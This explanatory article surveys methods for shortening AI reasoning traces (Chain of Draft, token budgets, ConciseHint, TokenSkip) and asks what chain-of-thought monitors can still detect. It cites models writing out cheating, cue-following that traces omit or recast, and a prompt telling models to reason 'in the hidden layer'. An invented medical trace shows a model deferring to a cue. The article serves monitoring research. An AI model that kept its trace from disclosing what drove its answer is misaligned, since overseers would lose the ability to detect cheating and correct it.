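# Shortening AI reasoning traces by prompting, token pruning and distillation, and what a monitor can still read

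## Reasoning traces, their cost, and what a monitor reads them for

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Older chat models wrote such text when a user asked them to think step by step. Reasoning models do it because they were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and each update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward normally depends on the final answer, not on the trace.

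*Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the process into two factors. For a question x, a trace z and an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The model writes a trace given the question, then an answer given both the question and the trace. Because the answer can depend directly on the question, a hint in the question can affect the answer even if the trace doesn't mention it.

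### What length costs

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. OpenAI bills these as output tokens, although customers never see them. A customer who sets the output limit too low can pay for the reasoning and get no visible answer, so OpenAI recommends that customers initially reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

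Long traces are also slow, because the model writes tokens one after another. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, gives a figure of 522.9 tokens per second for one B300, a current data-centre GPU, serving a single user with the smaller of two models. At that rate, a 2,000-token trace takes about 3.8 seconds before the answer begins, and a 20,000-token trace would take 38 seconds. In practice the longer trace would take rather more, because the model has to look back over a growing trace for every new token. Faster decoding methods help, but as *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* points out, they still have to produce the whole trace.

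Three families of methods shorten reasoning traces without reinforcement learning. In prompting, the user tells the model to be brief or gives it a token budget. In pruning, a program scores the tokens or whole steps of a finished trace and deletes those it rates unimportant. In distillation, developers teach a model to reason more briefly by fine-tuning it on short traces or bare answers that a model has written or rewritten.

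The families overlap because developers prune tokens from existing traces and then use the result as training data, as *DLER* (2025) describes. *AALC* (2025), for example, classifies TokenSkip, a token-pruning method, as supervised fine-tuning (further training of a model to reproduce given example outputs). Besides prompting and fine-tuning, *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) lists reinforcement learning with a length penalty, a term in the reward that favours shorter traces. Reinforcement learning of this kind is relevant to the other methods because researchers have run monitoring experiments on it.

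The share kept is a convenient measure for all of these shortening methods. It is the length of the shortened trace divided by the length of the original, so a share of 0.6 means the method saved 40% of the tokens.

### Why anyone reads a trace

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads the trace to find out what drove the answer, or whether the model is misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes an automated monitor that flags suspicious traces. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. This works surprisingly well because models that cheat often write down that they are cheating. The paper's examples include "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website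 instructed me to". Traces have also helped developers notice when a test was broken or when a model had recognised that it was being tested.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might contain such things. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

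A model's propensity to reason in its trace even when it doesn't need to is a much weaker basis for monitoring. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, studied commonsense and analytical questions, where a trace often improves accuracy only a little. It found that instruction-tuned and reasoning models often use the trace to justify an answer after the fact, so the answer may not depend on the steps a monitor reads.

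### An invented trace

The following example is invented, and so is the patient. A model receives a multiple-choice question about a 70-year-old who woke with one hot, swollen knee and whose X-ray shows calcium deposits in the cartilage. Option A is gout, and option C is pseudogout, a similar disease that calcium crystals cause. The deposits make C the better answer. The question also contains a sentence reporting that most of the model's colleagues favour A. Such an addition to the input, which may sway the answer, is a cue. The model writes:

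1. The patient is 70 and woke with one hot, swollen knee, and the X-ray shows calcium deposits in the cartilage.
2. Gout (A) and pseudogout (C) both cause sudden attacks in a single joint.
3. Calcium deposits in the cartilage point to pseudogout (C).
4. Most of my colleagues favour A, though, so I will defer to them.
5. Gout can also make a knee hot and swollen overnight, so A fits.
6. The answer is A.

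Sentence 4 is the disclosure, which identifies what changed the answer. In a real trace, a reader could not simply assume the disclosure is true. To check it, the reader can ask the model the same question several times without the cue and see whether the answer goes back to C.

### Two kinds of important step

Every method of shortening a reasoning trace depends on some idea of which steps are important. A step can be important because the model needs it to reach the right answer, or because a reader needs it to learn what determined the answer.

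In the knee example, sentence 3 gives the medical argument, and a model that stopped there would answer correctly. Sentence 4 leads away from the right answer, but it is the most important sentence for a monitor to read.

If someone deletes sentence 4 and lets the model answer from what is left, the model may well answer A again, because the cue is still in the question. A score that measures how far the answer shifts when a step is removed would then be close to zero for the disclosure. Deleting sentence 3 as well leaves 50 of the 72 words, a share of 0.69. The remaining text makes a case for gout: the findings, two candidates, a remark that gout fits, and the answer. A monitor would have no reason to flag this shorter trace, since it reads well and ends in the same answer as before.

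*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a general explanation for this. Training shapes the trace to help produce a highly rewarded output, while the monitor uses the trace to predict some property of that output. Monitoring succeeds if the trace happens to preserve the information the monitor needs in a usable form. An ordinary training objective doesn't reward preserving distinctions that only a monitor would use, so a short trace can be sufficient for the task but lack that information.

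The two meanings sometimes coincide. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang et al., 2026) uses competition mathematics to study which parts of a trace contribute to the final answer. When a mathematics problem has no hint attached, the steps that produce the answer more or less explain it, so a method that keeps those steps also keeps the explanation. This may not hold when something outside the argument, such as the colleagues' opinion, changes the answer. Good results on mathematics are therefore weak evidence about whether a method keeps disclosures of such influences.

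### Coverage, legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers use four terms for the quality of a trace, and a shortened trace can do well on one and badly on another.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score traces from 0 to 4 on both coverage and legibility. Coverage measures how much of the reasoning needed to reach the output appears in the trace. A complete proof scores 4 and a row of filler words scores 0. Legibility measures how well a human can follow the trace unaided. The scores are independent, so a trace in a language the user cannot read may get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Neither score penalises long-windedness.

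Emmons and colleagues used a language model as the grader and tested it on deliberately damaged traces. When they removed random paragraphs or the most important step, coverage fell while legibility often stayed high. Any method that shortens traces by deletion may therefore leave gaps that are hard to notice.

Coverage does not measure disclosure. Emmons et al. grade only traces that end in a correct answer, on problems hard enough to require reasoning, so they would leave the knee trace out of their average. But suppose the colleagues in the knee case had favoured the correct answer, C, and the model had deferred to them. With the deference cut out, the trace would still contain everything a human needs to get from the findings to pseudogout, and it could keep its full 4 for coverage.

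Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects what determines the model's answers. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually test it through behaviour. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show a second model a question and the first model's answer, and have it predict the first model's answer to a related question. It predicts once without the trace and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace delivers:

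gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the trace and 70% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The highest possible gain depends on how consistently the model answers. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, no predictor can do better than 60% on that question, however accurately the trace describes the model's reasoning.

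Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the trace. Guan, Wang et al. stress in *Monitoring Monitorability* that it depends on the monitor as well as the model. A perfectly faithful trace in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French. A trace can also be monitorable without being faithful. The knee trace could omit most of what went on inside the model, and a monitor could still tell from sentence 4 whether the colleagues' opinion affected the answer.

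### Scoring a monitor

Scoring a monitor requires knowing the truth about the property it is meant to detect. Guan and colleagues establish this in several ways. They add a cue and compare the answers with and without it, choose problems solvable only with one of a few known theorems, or set impossible coding tasks, where passing proves that the model cheated.

Their score, g-mean squared, is in its simple form a product of two rates:

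g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor flags 80 of 100 answers that a cue changed, and correctly leaves 90 of 100 that it did not change unflagged, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a true negative rate of zero, so it scores 0. One that flags at random with probability p scores p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25, the usual baseline for guessing.

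The reason for this choice is that F1, a standard score for classifiers, depends on how often a model misbehaves, which varies between models. The monitor just described has an F1 of 0.84 on the 200 answers. With 900 unmoved answers instead of 100 and the same two rates, its F1 falls to 0.59, while g-mean squared stays at 0.72. Anyone comparing a model before and after shortening needs this stability, since the shortened model may follow cues more or less often than the original.

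Experiments with cues need an adjusted true positive rate, because some answers would have matched the cue anyway. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options. Without a hint, the model guesses and picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so at least 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, of the matching answers must be due to it. A monitor that flags 71% or more of the matching answers gets an adjusted rate of 1, and one that flags 35% gets about 0.5. The score is this rate multiplied by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint.

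The adjustment is lenient. In the example, the hint determined 94% of the matching answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still receive the maximum score. Guan and colleagues advise choosing questions on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, which makes the adjustment less lenient.

### The concern about brevity

Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025 that a length penalty might cause a model to "shortcut important reasoning steps". They also listed training for shorter traces among the kinds of direct supervision that might make the trace a less faithful reflection of how the model decides. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) added that limits on reasoning time or tokens give models an incentive to reason less. The accompanying paper by Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor,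 and it named length penalties as one reason to expect monitorability to decline.

These warnings are mostly about reinforcement learning and apply to the other methods only by analogy. Prompting a model to be brief doesn't change its weights. Pruning removes tokens that score low on a chosen measure, and distillation trains a model to imitate short examples. Each method could keep the disclosure or lose it, and the reason for losing it would differ from one method to another.

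There is also a decent argument that the concern is overstated. Lewis-Lim and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, whereas admitting that a user's suggestion influenced the answer may need only one sentence. In the knee trace, the admission takes 13 of the 72 words, so a model under pressure to save tokens could save more by cutting other text.

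But even a short sentence can be reworded. In the same paper's reinforcement-learning experiments, where monitorability mostly held up, the cue was missing from some of the shortest traces and recast in others as confirmation of a medical argument. Recast this way, sentence 4 might become "Colleagues rightly favour A". This shortens it from thirteen words to four and keeps the mention of the colleagues, but omits that the model deferred to them.

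## Chain of Draft and other instructions to reason briefly

The easiest way to shorten a reasoning trace is to ask for a shorter one. This requires no training or access to the model's weights, so any customer of a commercial model can try it. *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposed telling the model to think step by step but keep each step to five words at most. Later papers often use this instruction as a baseline.

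### The five-word rule

Xu and colleagues at Zoom took the idea from how people solve problems on paper, jotting down little more than intermediate results. Their prompt combines the instruction to limit each step to five words with a few worked examples, for which they wrote the short drafts by hand. Nothing enforces the limit, so a model can still write a twenty-word step, and it can write any number of steps.

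The Chain of Draft paper illustrates the method with a school problem. Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. How many did he give away? With the ordinary instruction to think step by step, the sample response takes six numbered steps to restate both quantities, explain that the answer is their difference, set up the subtraction in words, put in the figures and work it out. With Chain of Draft, the whole trace is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

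Xu and colleagues regard Jason, Denny and the lollipops as irrelevant detail and argue that the short version is still transparent. They are right about this problem, because the answer depends only on the arithmetic, which the equation shows in full.

### The published numbers

The main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two flagship chat models of the time. The tasks were GSM8K (a standard set of school maths problems), commonsense questions about dates and about sports, and a puzzle in which the model must track whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

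| Task | Model | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, Chain of Draft | Tokens, step by step | Tokens, Chain of Draft | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 95.4% | 91.1% | 205.1 | 43.9 | 0.21 |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 91.4% | 190.0 | 39.8 | 0.21 |
| Dates | GPT-4o | 90.2% | 88.1% | 75.7 | 30.2 | 0.40 |
| Dates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0% | 89.7% | 172.5 | 31.3 | 0.18 |
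| Sports | GPT-4o | 95.9% | 98.3% | 28.7 | 15.0 | 0.52 |
| Sports | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2% | 97.3% | 189.4 | 14.3 | 0.08 |
| Coin flips | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 52.4 | 16.8 | 0.32 |
| Coin flips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 135.3 | 18.9 | 0.14 |
| GSM8K, no examples | GPT-4o | 94.8% | 84.4% | 278.4 | 76.4 | 0.27 |
| GSM8K, no examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 65.5% | 248.8 | 73.7 | 0.30 |

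The abstract claims that Chain of Draft "matches or surpasses" ordinary step-by-step prompting in accuracy, with as little as 7.6% of the tokens. The accuracy claim holds for sports and coin flips, and for Claude on dates, but not for GSM8K. There, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 4.6% to 8.9% and Claude's from 4.2% to 8.6%, so the number of wrong answers roughly doubled.

The 7.6% figure comes from a single result, Claude on sports questions, and is low largely because Claude's baseline was long. When told to think step by step, Claude wrote 189 tokens per question, while GPT-4o wrote 29 and scored higher. The two models' drafts were almost equally long, so GPT-4o's drafts still used about half as many tokens as its own baseline.

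Chain of Draft depends heavily on its hand-written examples, as the last two rows show. Without them, Claude scored 65.5% on GSM8K, only 3.6 points higher than with no reasoning at all. Xu and colleagues suspect that such drafts are rare in training data, so a model needs to see some before it can write good ones. Prompting with only the instruction to limit each step to five words is therefore a considerably weaker method.

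The paper also tested four models of 3 billion parameters or fewer on GSM8K, and even with examples, all of them lost more accuracy than the large models had. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 70.7% to 52.5%, and Zoom's own 2.3-billion-parameter model fell from 77.7% to 50.9%. Xu and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on drafts would help, but users could then no longer apply the method by prompting alone.

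### Concise prompts, token budgets and the accuracy-length curve

Before Chain of Draft, Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, added "Be concise" and one concisely worked example to a step-by-step prompt. This shortened answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by an average of 48.7% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but GPT-3.5's accuracy on the two maths exams dropped by 27.69%, an early sign that weaker models need the extra words more. The cost fell by only about 23%, because customers also pay for the input, which concise prompting barely shortens.

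Another approach is to give the model a token budget for the whole answer. Easy questions need fewer tokens than hard ones, so TALE-EP, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a separate budget for each question. The model guesses the minimum number of tokens the question requires, then reasons in a second call under an instruction to use that many. Xu and colleagues object that the extra call takes time and that the method relies on the model's ability to predict how hard a question will be. Their own rule limits the length of each step but not the number of steps, so the model doesn't have to make that prediction.

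Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 prompts on three sets of maths problems. Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps, while others required bullet points, equations only, no spaces, bad grammar or Chinese. When they plotted average trace length against accuracy, nearly all the prompts fell close to one curve. They conclude that a trace's length matters far more for accuracy than its wording.

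On the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, GPT-4o lost little accuracy until its responses became very short. Thinking step by step gave 80.8% accuracy at 585 tokens, and "Be concise" gave 80.4% at 415. An instruction not to use proper grammar still gave 78.8% at 189 tokens. Answering with no reasoning took 9 tokens and gave 41.8%.

The fit is looser for weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% using 193 tokens with bullet points, but 63.4% using 304 tokens with equations alone. All the questions were mathematical, and Lee and colleagues say other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

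To explain the curve, they propose that every question has a "token complexity" for a given model. If τ is that threshold, the hypothesis is:

answer correct if and only if trace length ≥ τ

On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens. With two exceptions, every prompt that produced a longer trace led to the right answer, and every prompt that produced a shorter one led to a wrong answer. Across five models and three datasets, this rule correctly classified 90% to 97% of answers. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the same 31 answers they then classified. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, fits the rule perfectly even if length has no effect.

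If the hypothesis is roughly true, the ideal trace is exactly τ tokens long for each question the model can solve. On GSM8K that would average 24 tokens for GPT-4o, against 190 for "Be concise" and 266 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Lee and colleagues present this as room for improvement, but it is less welcome for a monitor, because a trace with only the tokens the answer requires has no room for a sentence like the 13-word disclosure in the invented knee trace. That disclosure would take about 17 tokens, based on Renze and Guven's figure of about 1.3 tokens per English word.

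TALE-EP did slightly worse than the curve. On the MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o used more tokens with TALE-EP than with the bad-grammar prompt and was slightly less accurate. Models already write more on harder questions without being told to, and TALE-EP's budgets tracked difficulty no better. The rank correlation between length and estimated token complexity was 0.51 for TALE-EP and 0.54 for the bad-grammar prompt, which sets no budget.

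If wording makes little difference to accuracy at a given length, as the curve suggests, a developer who wants short traces can make them easier to monitor by choosing a readable style, such as bullet points, over text without spaces. But a developer who looks only at accuracy and length has no reason to make that choice.

Brevity may also improve accuracy on some questions. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, limited answers to under 50 words on maths problems and to 10 on reading comprehension. Large models gained 26 points and small ones lost 3. However, the test used only the 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which small models had beaten large ones. Large models had done badly on those problems with the usual prompt, so almost any change of prompt had room to improve their scores. The result suggests that writing a long answer sometimes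 leads a model away from the right one, but it is weak evidence about the other 1,370 problems.

### Do short steps make a short trace?

Chain of Draft limits the length of each step but not the number of steps. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that a model could write more steps to make up for shorter ones, so the total length might not fall.

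Their own tests, run without worked examples, included two reasoning models. With Chain of Draft, OpenAI's o3-mini used 806 tokens per GSM8K problem, up from 422 with the step-by-step prompt, and its token use also rose on the other three maths benchmarks. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, since the totals don't separate extra steps from other uses of tokens, which could include working out how to comply with the rule.

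QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, behaved differently. Its GSM8K traces shrank from 1,562 tokens to 682, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 52%. Part of that drop may come from something other than lost reasoning, perhaps the format of the answers, because the model scored 93% with the same instruction on MathQA, which Gong and colleagues describe as the more demanding benchmark.

Token budgets did even worse on these reasoning models. TALE-EP cut GPT-4o's token count on GSM8K from 274 to 99, but raised o3-mini's from 422 to 2,414 and QwQ-32B's from 1,562 to 4,325. The counts include both the call that estimates the budget and the call that produces the answer, and a reasoning model can evidently generate a lot of text before settling on either.

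Gong and colleagues proposed a rival prompt that tells the model to solve problems "fully in your hidden layer thinking" and to write a single line of reasoning only when necessary. It cut token use by an average of 47.62% compared with step-by-step prompting. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed (94.25% to 93.95% across four models), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 90% to about 70% on MathQA. For monitoring, this is the most worrying of these instructions because it explicitly tells the model to keep its reasoning out of the text. Where accuracy holds up, the model evidently didn't need to write the missing steps, and a monitor can't read them.

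*Merlin's Whisper* (Xia, Du and colleagues, 2025) also found modest savings when it tested Chain of Draft on three open reasoning models and four maths benchmarks. The method worked fairly well on GSM8K, where it cut Qwen3-14B's traces to 45% of their original length with no loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, it cut the same model's traces only to 94%, and a smaller DeepSeek model wrote slightly more than before. Across all four benchmarks, the models' traces were 79% to 93% of their original length, because the hard problems have by far the longest traces. With the plain instruction "Be concise", the range was 88% to 97%.

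Xia and colleagues then had GPT-4o invent more persuasive prompts. One cites a supposed 2022 MIT study that found concise explanations to be 92% as effective as long ones. With this addition, Qwen3-32B answered a simple percentage question in 59 tokens, down from 563. Prompts of this kind brought Qwen3-14B's overall share down to 0.63, again with no loss of accuracy. The 59-token trace contains the whole calculation but doesn't mention the study, so a reader of the trace couldn't detect its influence. Nobody was misled in this case, since the study affected only the length and the answer was correct.

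The pattern is similar for programming. *SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven reasoning models on two sets of Python problems and found that a request for concise reasoning cut token use by between 0.2% and 50.5%. Qwen3-8B used about 31% fewer tokens on both sets and became more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 20.9% fewer on one set, but its accuracy fell by 5.55 points. The largest reductions came from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that was already the tersest, at fewer than 500 tokens per problem. Huang and colleagues suggest that its built-in control over reasoning length made it more responsive. They conclude that such prompts have limited effect and depend too much on the model to control reasoning length reliably.

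Some of what a reasoning model writes can be cut without depriving a monitor of information. Huang and colleagues examined 3,298 traces that had reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens and found that at least 86.4% were stuck repeating the same passage. But a general request for brevity isn't limited to repetition, so it can also remove disclosures that a monitor could have used.

### Hints during generation

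An instruction at the start of the prompt may have little effect on a model that is thousands of tokens into its trace. *ConciseHint* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeats the instruction while the model is reasoning. It stops the model at intervals, inserts "make answer concise!" into the trace, and lets the model continue.

The interval grows with the trace. If l is the number of tokens written so far, the program waits for

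τ = 128 + 0.2 × l

more tokens before it adds the next hint. (This τ is an interval and has nothing to do with token complexity.) The first hint comes after 128 tokens and the next after about 154 more. By the time the trace has reached 4,096 tokens, the gap is about 947. Tang and colleagues assume that a long trace means a hard question, for which too much pressure would be harmful.

They also found that the hint's position matters. The program inserts it into the block of text that the model has just written, at the beginning for the first block and up to 80% of the way through for later ones. When they put it at the end instead, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 55.25% to 43.03%. The model tended to stop thinking right after the hint, or to repeat what it had written after the previous one. Inserting hints too often also lowered accuracy. With one every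 64 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 45.33% on AIME 2024, compared with 67.00% at the adaptive interval.

With the default settings, the hints cut Qwen3-4B's average token count on GSM8K from 2,381 to 1,213 and kept its accuracy within a tenth of a point. "Be concise" alone reduced the count only to 1,597. Combined with a prompt telling the model to match length to difficulty, the hints reduced it to 839, or 35% of the original. Results on harder material were mixed. On the science questions, the hints alone cut the same model's tokens by 42%, but its accuracy fell from 53.13% to 48.12%, while Qwen3-8B used 35% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, the savings for both models were below 10%.

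Unlike an ordinary prompt, ConciseHint inserts into the reasoning trace sentences that the model didn't write, ahead of text it had already written. A monitor that doesn't know about these insertions might mistake an abrupt ending for the model's own decision to stop.

### Coding agents and the caveman prompt

*Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (Yang, 2025) tested the five-word rule on 300 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Lite, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Average output fell from 1,188 tokens to 658, or 55% of its previous length. Yang contrasts this with the 7.6% in the original Chain of Draft paper and attributes the difference to the complexity of software. But the 7.6% came from sports questions, not mathematical reasoning as Yang states. The figure for maths was 21%, so the gap is real but smaller than Yang suggests.

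Part of the gap may also come from the code itself, since a five-word limit on reasoning steps can't shorten a patch. Claude used 277 tokens when it gave only the solution. Subtracting those from both totals gives a share of about 0.42 for the reasoning alone, though this is a rough estimate because the patches may differ in length.

Yang reports that the patches kept over 90% of their quality, scoring 8.2 out of 10 compared with 8.7. A language model gave these scores on about 50 of the 300 tasks, which is much weaker evidence than running the benchmark's own tests. His remarks on failures are more interesting for monitoring. In a fix for SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, the short drafts didn't spell out the possible attacks. A reviewer would see that the model had changed the code, but not which threats it had considered.

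In 2026 a prompt that makes models write like cavemen went viral, with an advertised saving of 65%. In *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, Cavaglione (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once with the prompt and once without it on each task. Over the 92 tasks that gave a valid comparison, the prompt reduced average output by 14%, from 15,300 tokens to 13,200, and cost by 12%. The agent solved 83 tasks with the prompt and 86 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

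Cavaglione's explanation is that a coding agent writes little prose. Only 13.3% of the ordinary output was narrative text, and the rest was code, file contents and commands, which have to be exact. The 65% came from chat, where prose makes up over 90% of the output. His figures suggest that most of the 14% saving came from writing less code or making fewer tool calls rather than from terser prose. If the prose shares apply to the average run, prose accounted for only about 800 of the 2,100 tokens saved.

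On 34% of the tasks, the caveman version used more tokens than the ordinary one. In the worst case it used twice as many, because the agent made 69 tool calls instead of 24 and edited a second file unnecessarily. Cavaglione thinks a model told to be terse tends to use the tokens it saves on extra exploration. That could be so, but agents vary from run to run even with identical prompts, and one run of each kind is not enough to separate the effect of the prompt from that variation.

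The caveman prompt sets the style in which a model addresses the user, but a reasoning model can still think at length in a hidden trace before giving a terse answer. Cavaglione divides the output into prose and structured content and doesn't count hidden reasoning separately, so we can't tell from his 14% figure whether any hidden trace became shorter.

A developer who can read the hidden trace might lose no information under the caveman prompt, but a user who can read only the visible commentary loses a good deal. On one task, the ordinary agent wrote 20 passages of commentary and the caveman agent wrote 2, though both produced the same patch. Cavaglione advises individual users not to bother with the prompt, partly because the commentary lets them see why the model is doing something.

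### The knee trace in five-word steps

None of these experiments tested whether a short trace still discloses what changed the answer. The invented knee case at least shows what could happen. What follows is reasoning from that example, not a result. With the five-word rule, the model might write:

1. Age 70, swollen knee, calcification.
2. Gout or pseudogout.
3. Calcium suggests C.
4. Colleagues favour A.
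5. Gout fits too.
6. Answer: A.

This takes 19 words instead of 72 (26%), and every step follows the rule. A careful reader would notice that the trace favours C in step 3, then mentions the colleagues, and ends at A. But the reader could no longer tell how the colleagues' opinion affected the answer. The model may have deferred to them, or it may have noted their view, set it aside, and decided on medical grounds that gout was more likely. The original sentence made this clear with the words "so I will defer to them", and the short version has no equivalent.

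The five-word limit doesn't force the model to leave out a disclosure, since "Deferring to colleagues: A" takes only four words. Whether the disclosure appears depends on what the model treats as worth a step. The worked examples probably influence that strongly, given how badly Claude did without them. The lollipop draft leaves out the people and keeps only the quantities. A model that imitates it in the knee case might keep the calcium and drop the colleagues, because they are not part of the medical problem.

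Short drafts also tend to lose words such as "so", "because" and "although". Arithmetic can do without them, since the equation shows how one line follows from another. But in the knee trace, "so" connects the colleagues' opinion to the answer. An instruction to drop grammar or talk like a caveman could remove these words.

A developer could try adding a worked example in which the model defers to someone and says so in five words, but would have to test whether it helps. Researchers have tested how often models keep their disclosures under tight token budgets.

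## TokenSkip: training on traces with low-importance tokens removed

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier to select which words to drop from a reasoning trace, whereas with a prompt for brevity the model itself does this. The classifier scores every token in a finished trace, a program deletes the lowest-scoring tokens, and the model learns from the shortened traces to write in the same clipped style. The scoring method comes from prompt compression, which shortens long documents before a model reads them.

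### The procedure

TokenSkip works as follows:

1. The developer has the model solve a set of training problems and collects its traces.
2. The developer throws out every trace that ends in a wrong answer.
3. The classifier scores each token in the remaining traces.
4. For each trace, a program picks a ratio at random from 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. It keeps that share of the tokens, choosing those with the highest scores and leaving them in their original order. The final answer stays whole.
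5. The program writes the ratio after the question, and the developer fine-tunes the model to produce the shortened trace and the answer.
6. A user adds a ratio, say 0.6, to a new question, and the model writes a trace of roughly that relative length.

TokenSkip takes little compute to train. Xia and colleagues used about 7,500 problems from each of two maths collections and adjusted only 0.2% of their largest model's weights. Training that model took about two and a half hours on two consumer graphics cards.

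TokenSkip deletes tokens only from the training data. After training, the model writes the short trace directly, so no full version exists for a monitor to read.

The paper's formula for step 4 doesn't match its results. For a ratio γ and scores I(c), it reads:

I_γ = the γ-th percentile of the scores

keep token c if I(c) ≥ I_γ

With a ratio γ of 0.9, this formula puts the threshold at the 90th percentile and keeps only the top tenth of the tokens, or 20 out of 200. But at 0.9, the traces of one fine-tuned model were 93% as long as before. The ratio must therefore be the share kept, which would put the threshold at the (1 − γ) percentile. The error probably comes from an earlier method that used the same formula, but with the number standing for the share removed. At a ratio of 0.5, both readings give the same threshold.

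### Two ways to score a token

That earlier method is Selective Context, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*. It scores a token by its surprisal, meaning how unexpected a language model finds it after the text so far:

I(x) = −log₂ P(x | earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10 bits. Deleting a low-scoring token should lose little information, because a model can fill in a predictable word. Li and colleagues found that deleting low-scoring text worked considerably better than deleting text at random on news articles, scientific papers and chat logs.

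Surprisal has a drawback for arithmetic because it gives low scores to the predictable results of calculations. After "26 − 5 =", for example, a competent model is nearly certain that "21" comes next. Xia and colleagues also point out that tokens near the end of a sentence tend to score low simply because of their position.

They therefore used a different score in their main experiments, taken from *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It comes from a classifier with 355 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most language models. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word to estimate the probability that the word is worth keeping. Pan and colleagues trained it on labels from GPT-4, so its scores reflect GPT-4's judgments of importance.

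### What the classifier learned to keep

Pan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to shorten texts by removing unimportant words, without changing or reordering the rest. They told it to make each text as short as it could while keeping enough words to reconstruct the original as closely as possible. GPT-4 didn't always follow these instructions, so a second program compared each short version with the original and marked the matching words in the original as "preserve" and the rest as "discard". Pan and colleagues dropped the examples with the most changed words and those with the worst matches.

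The texts were 5,169 transcripts of city council meetings in six major US cities, from *MeetingBank* (2023). GPT-4 cut them from an average of 3,635 tokens to 1,415 (39%) and tended to keep nouns, adjectives and numerals.

A TokenSkip score therefore estimates how likely GPT-4 would have been to keep a word when condensing the minutes of a council meeting. The classifier can't measure the word's effect on the answer, because it never runs the reasoning model and, in TokenSkip, its input is the trace without the question.

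The score doesn't measure usefulness to a monitor either, although GPT-4 was given a fairly close goal, which was to keep enough words for a reader to rebuild the whole text. If a reader could do that, a monitor would lose nothing. A disclosure should survive under that standard because it is hard to guess from the other words. But the classifier learned from the words GPT-4 chose to keep in transcripts of council meetings, where hesitations and repeated phrases are mostly noise. In a reasoning trace, a word like "wait" may mark the point where the model changes course.

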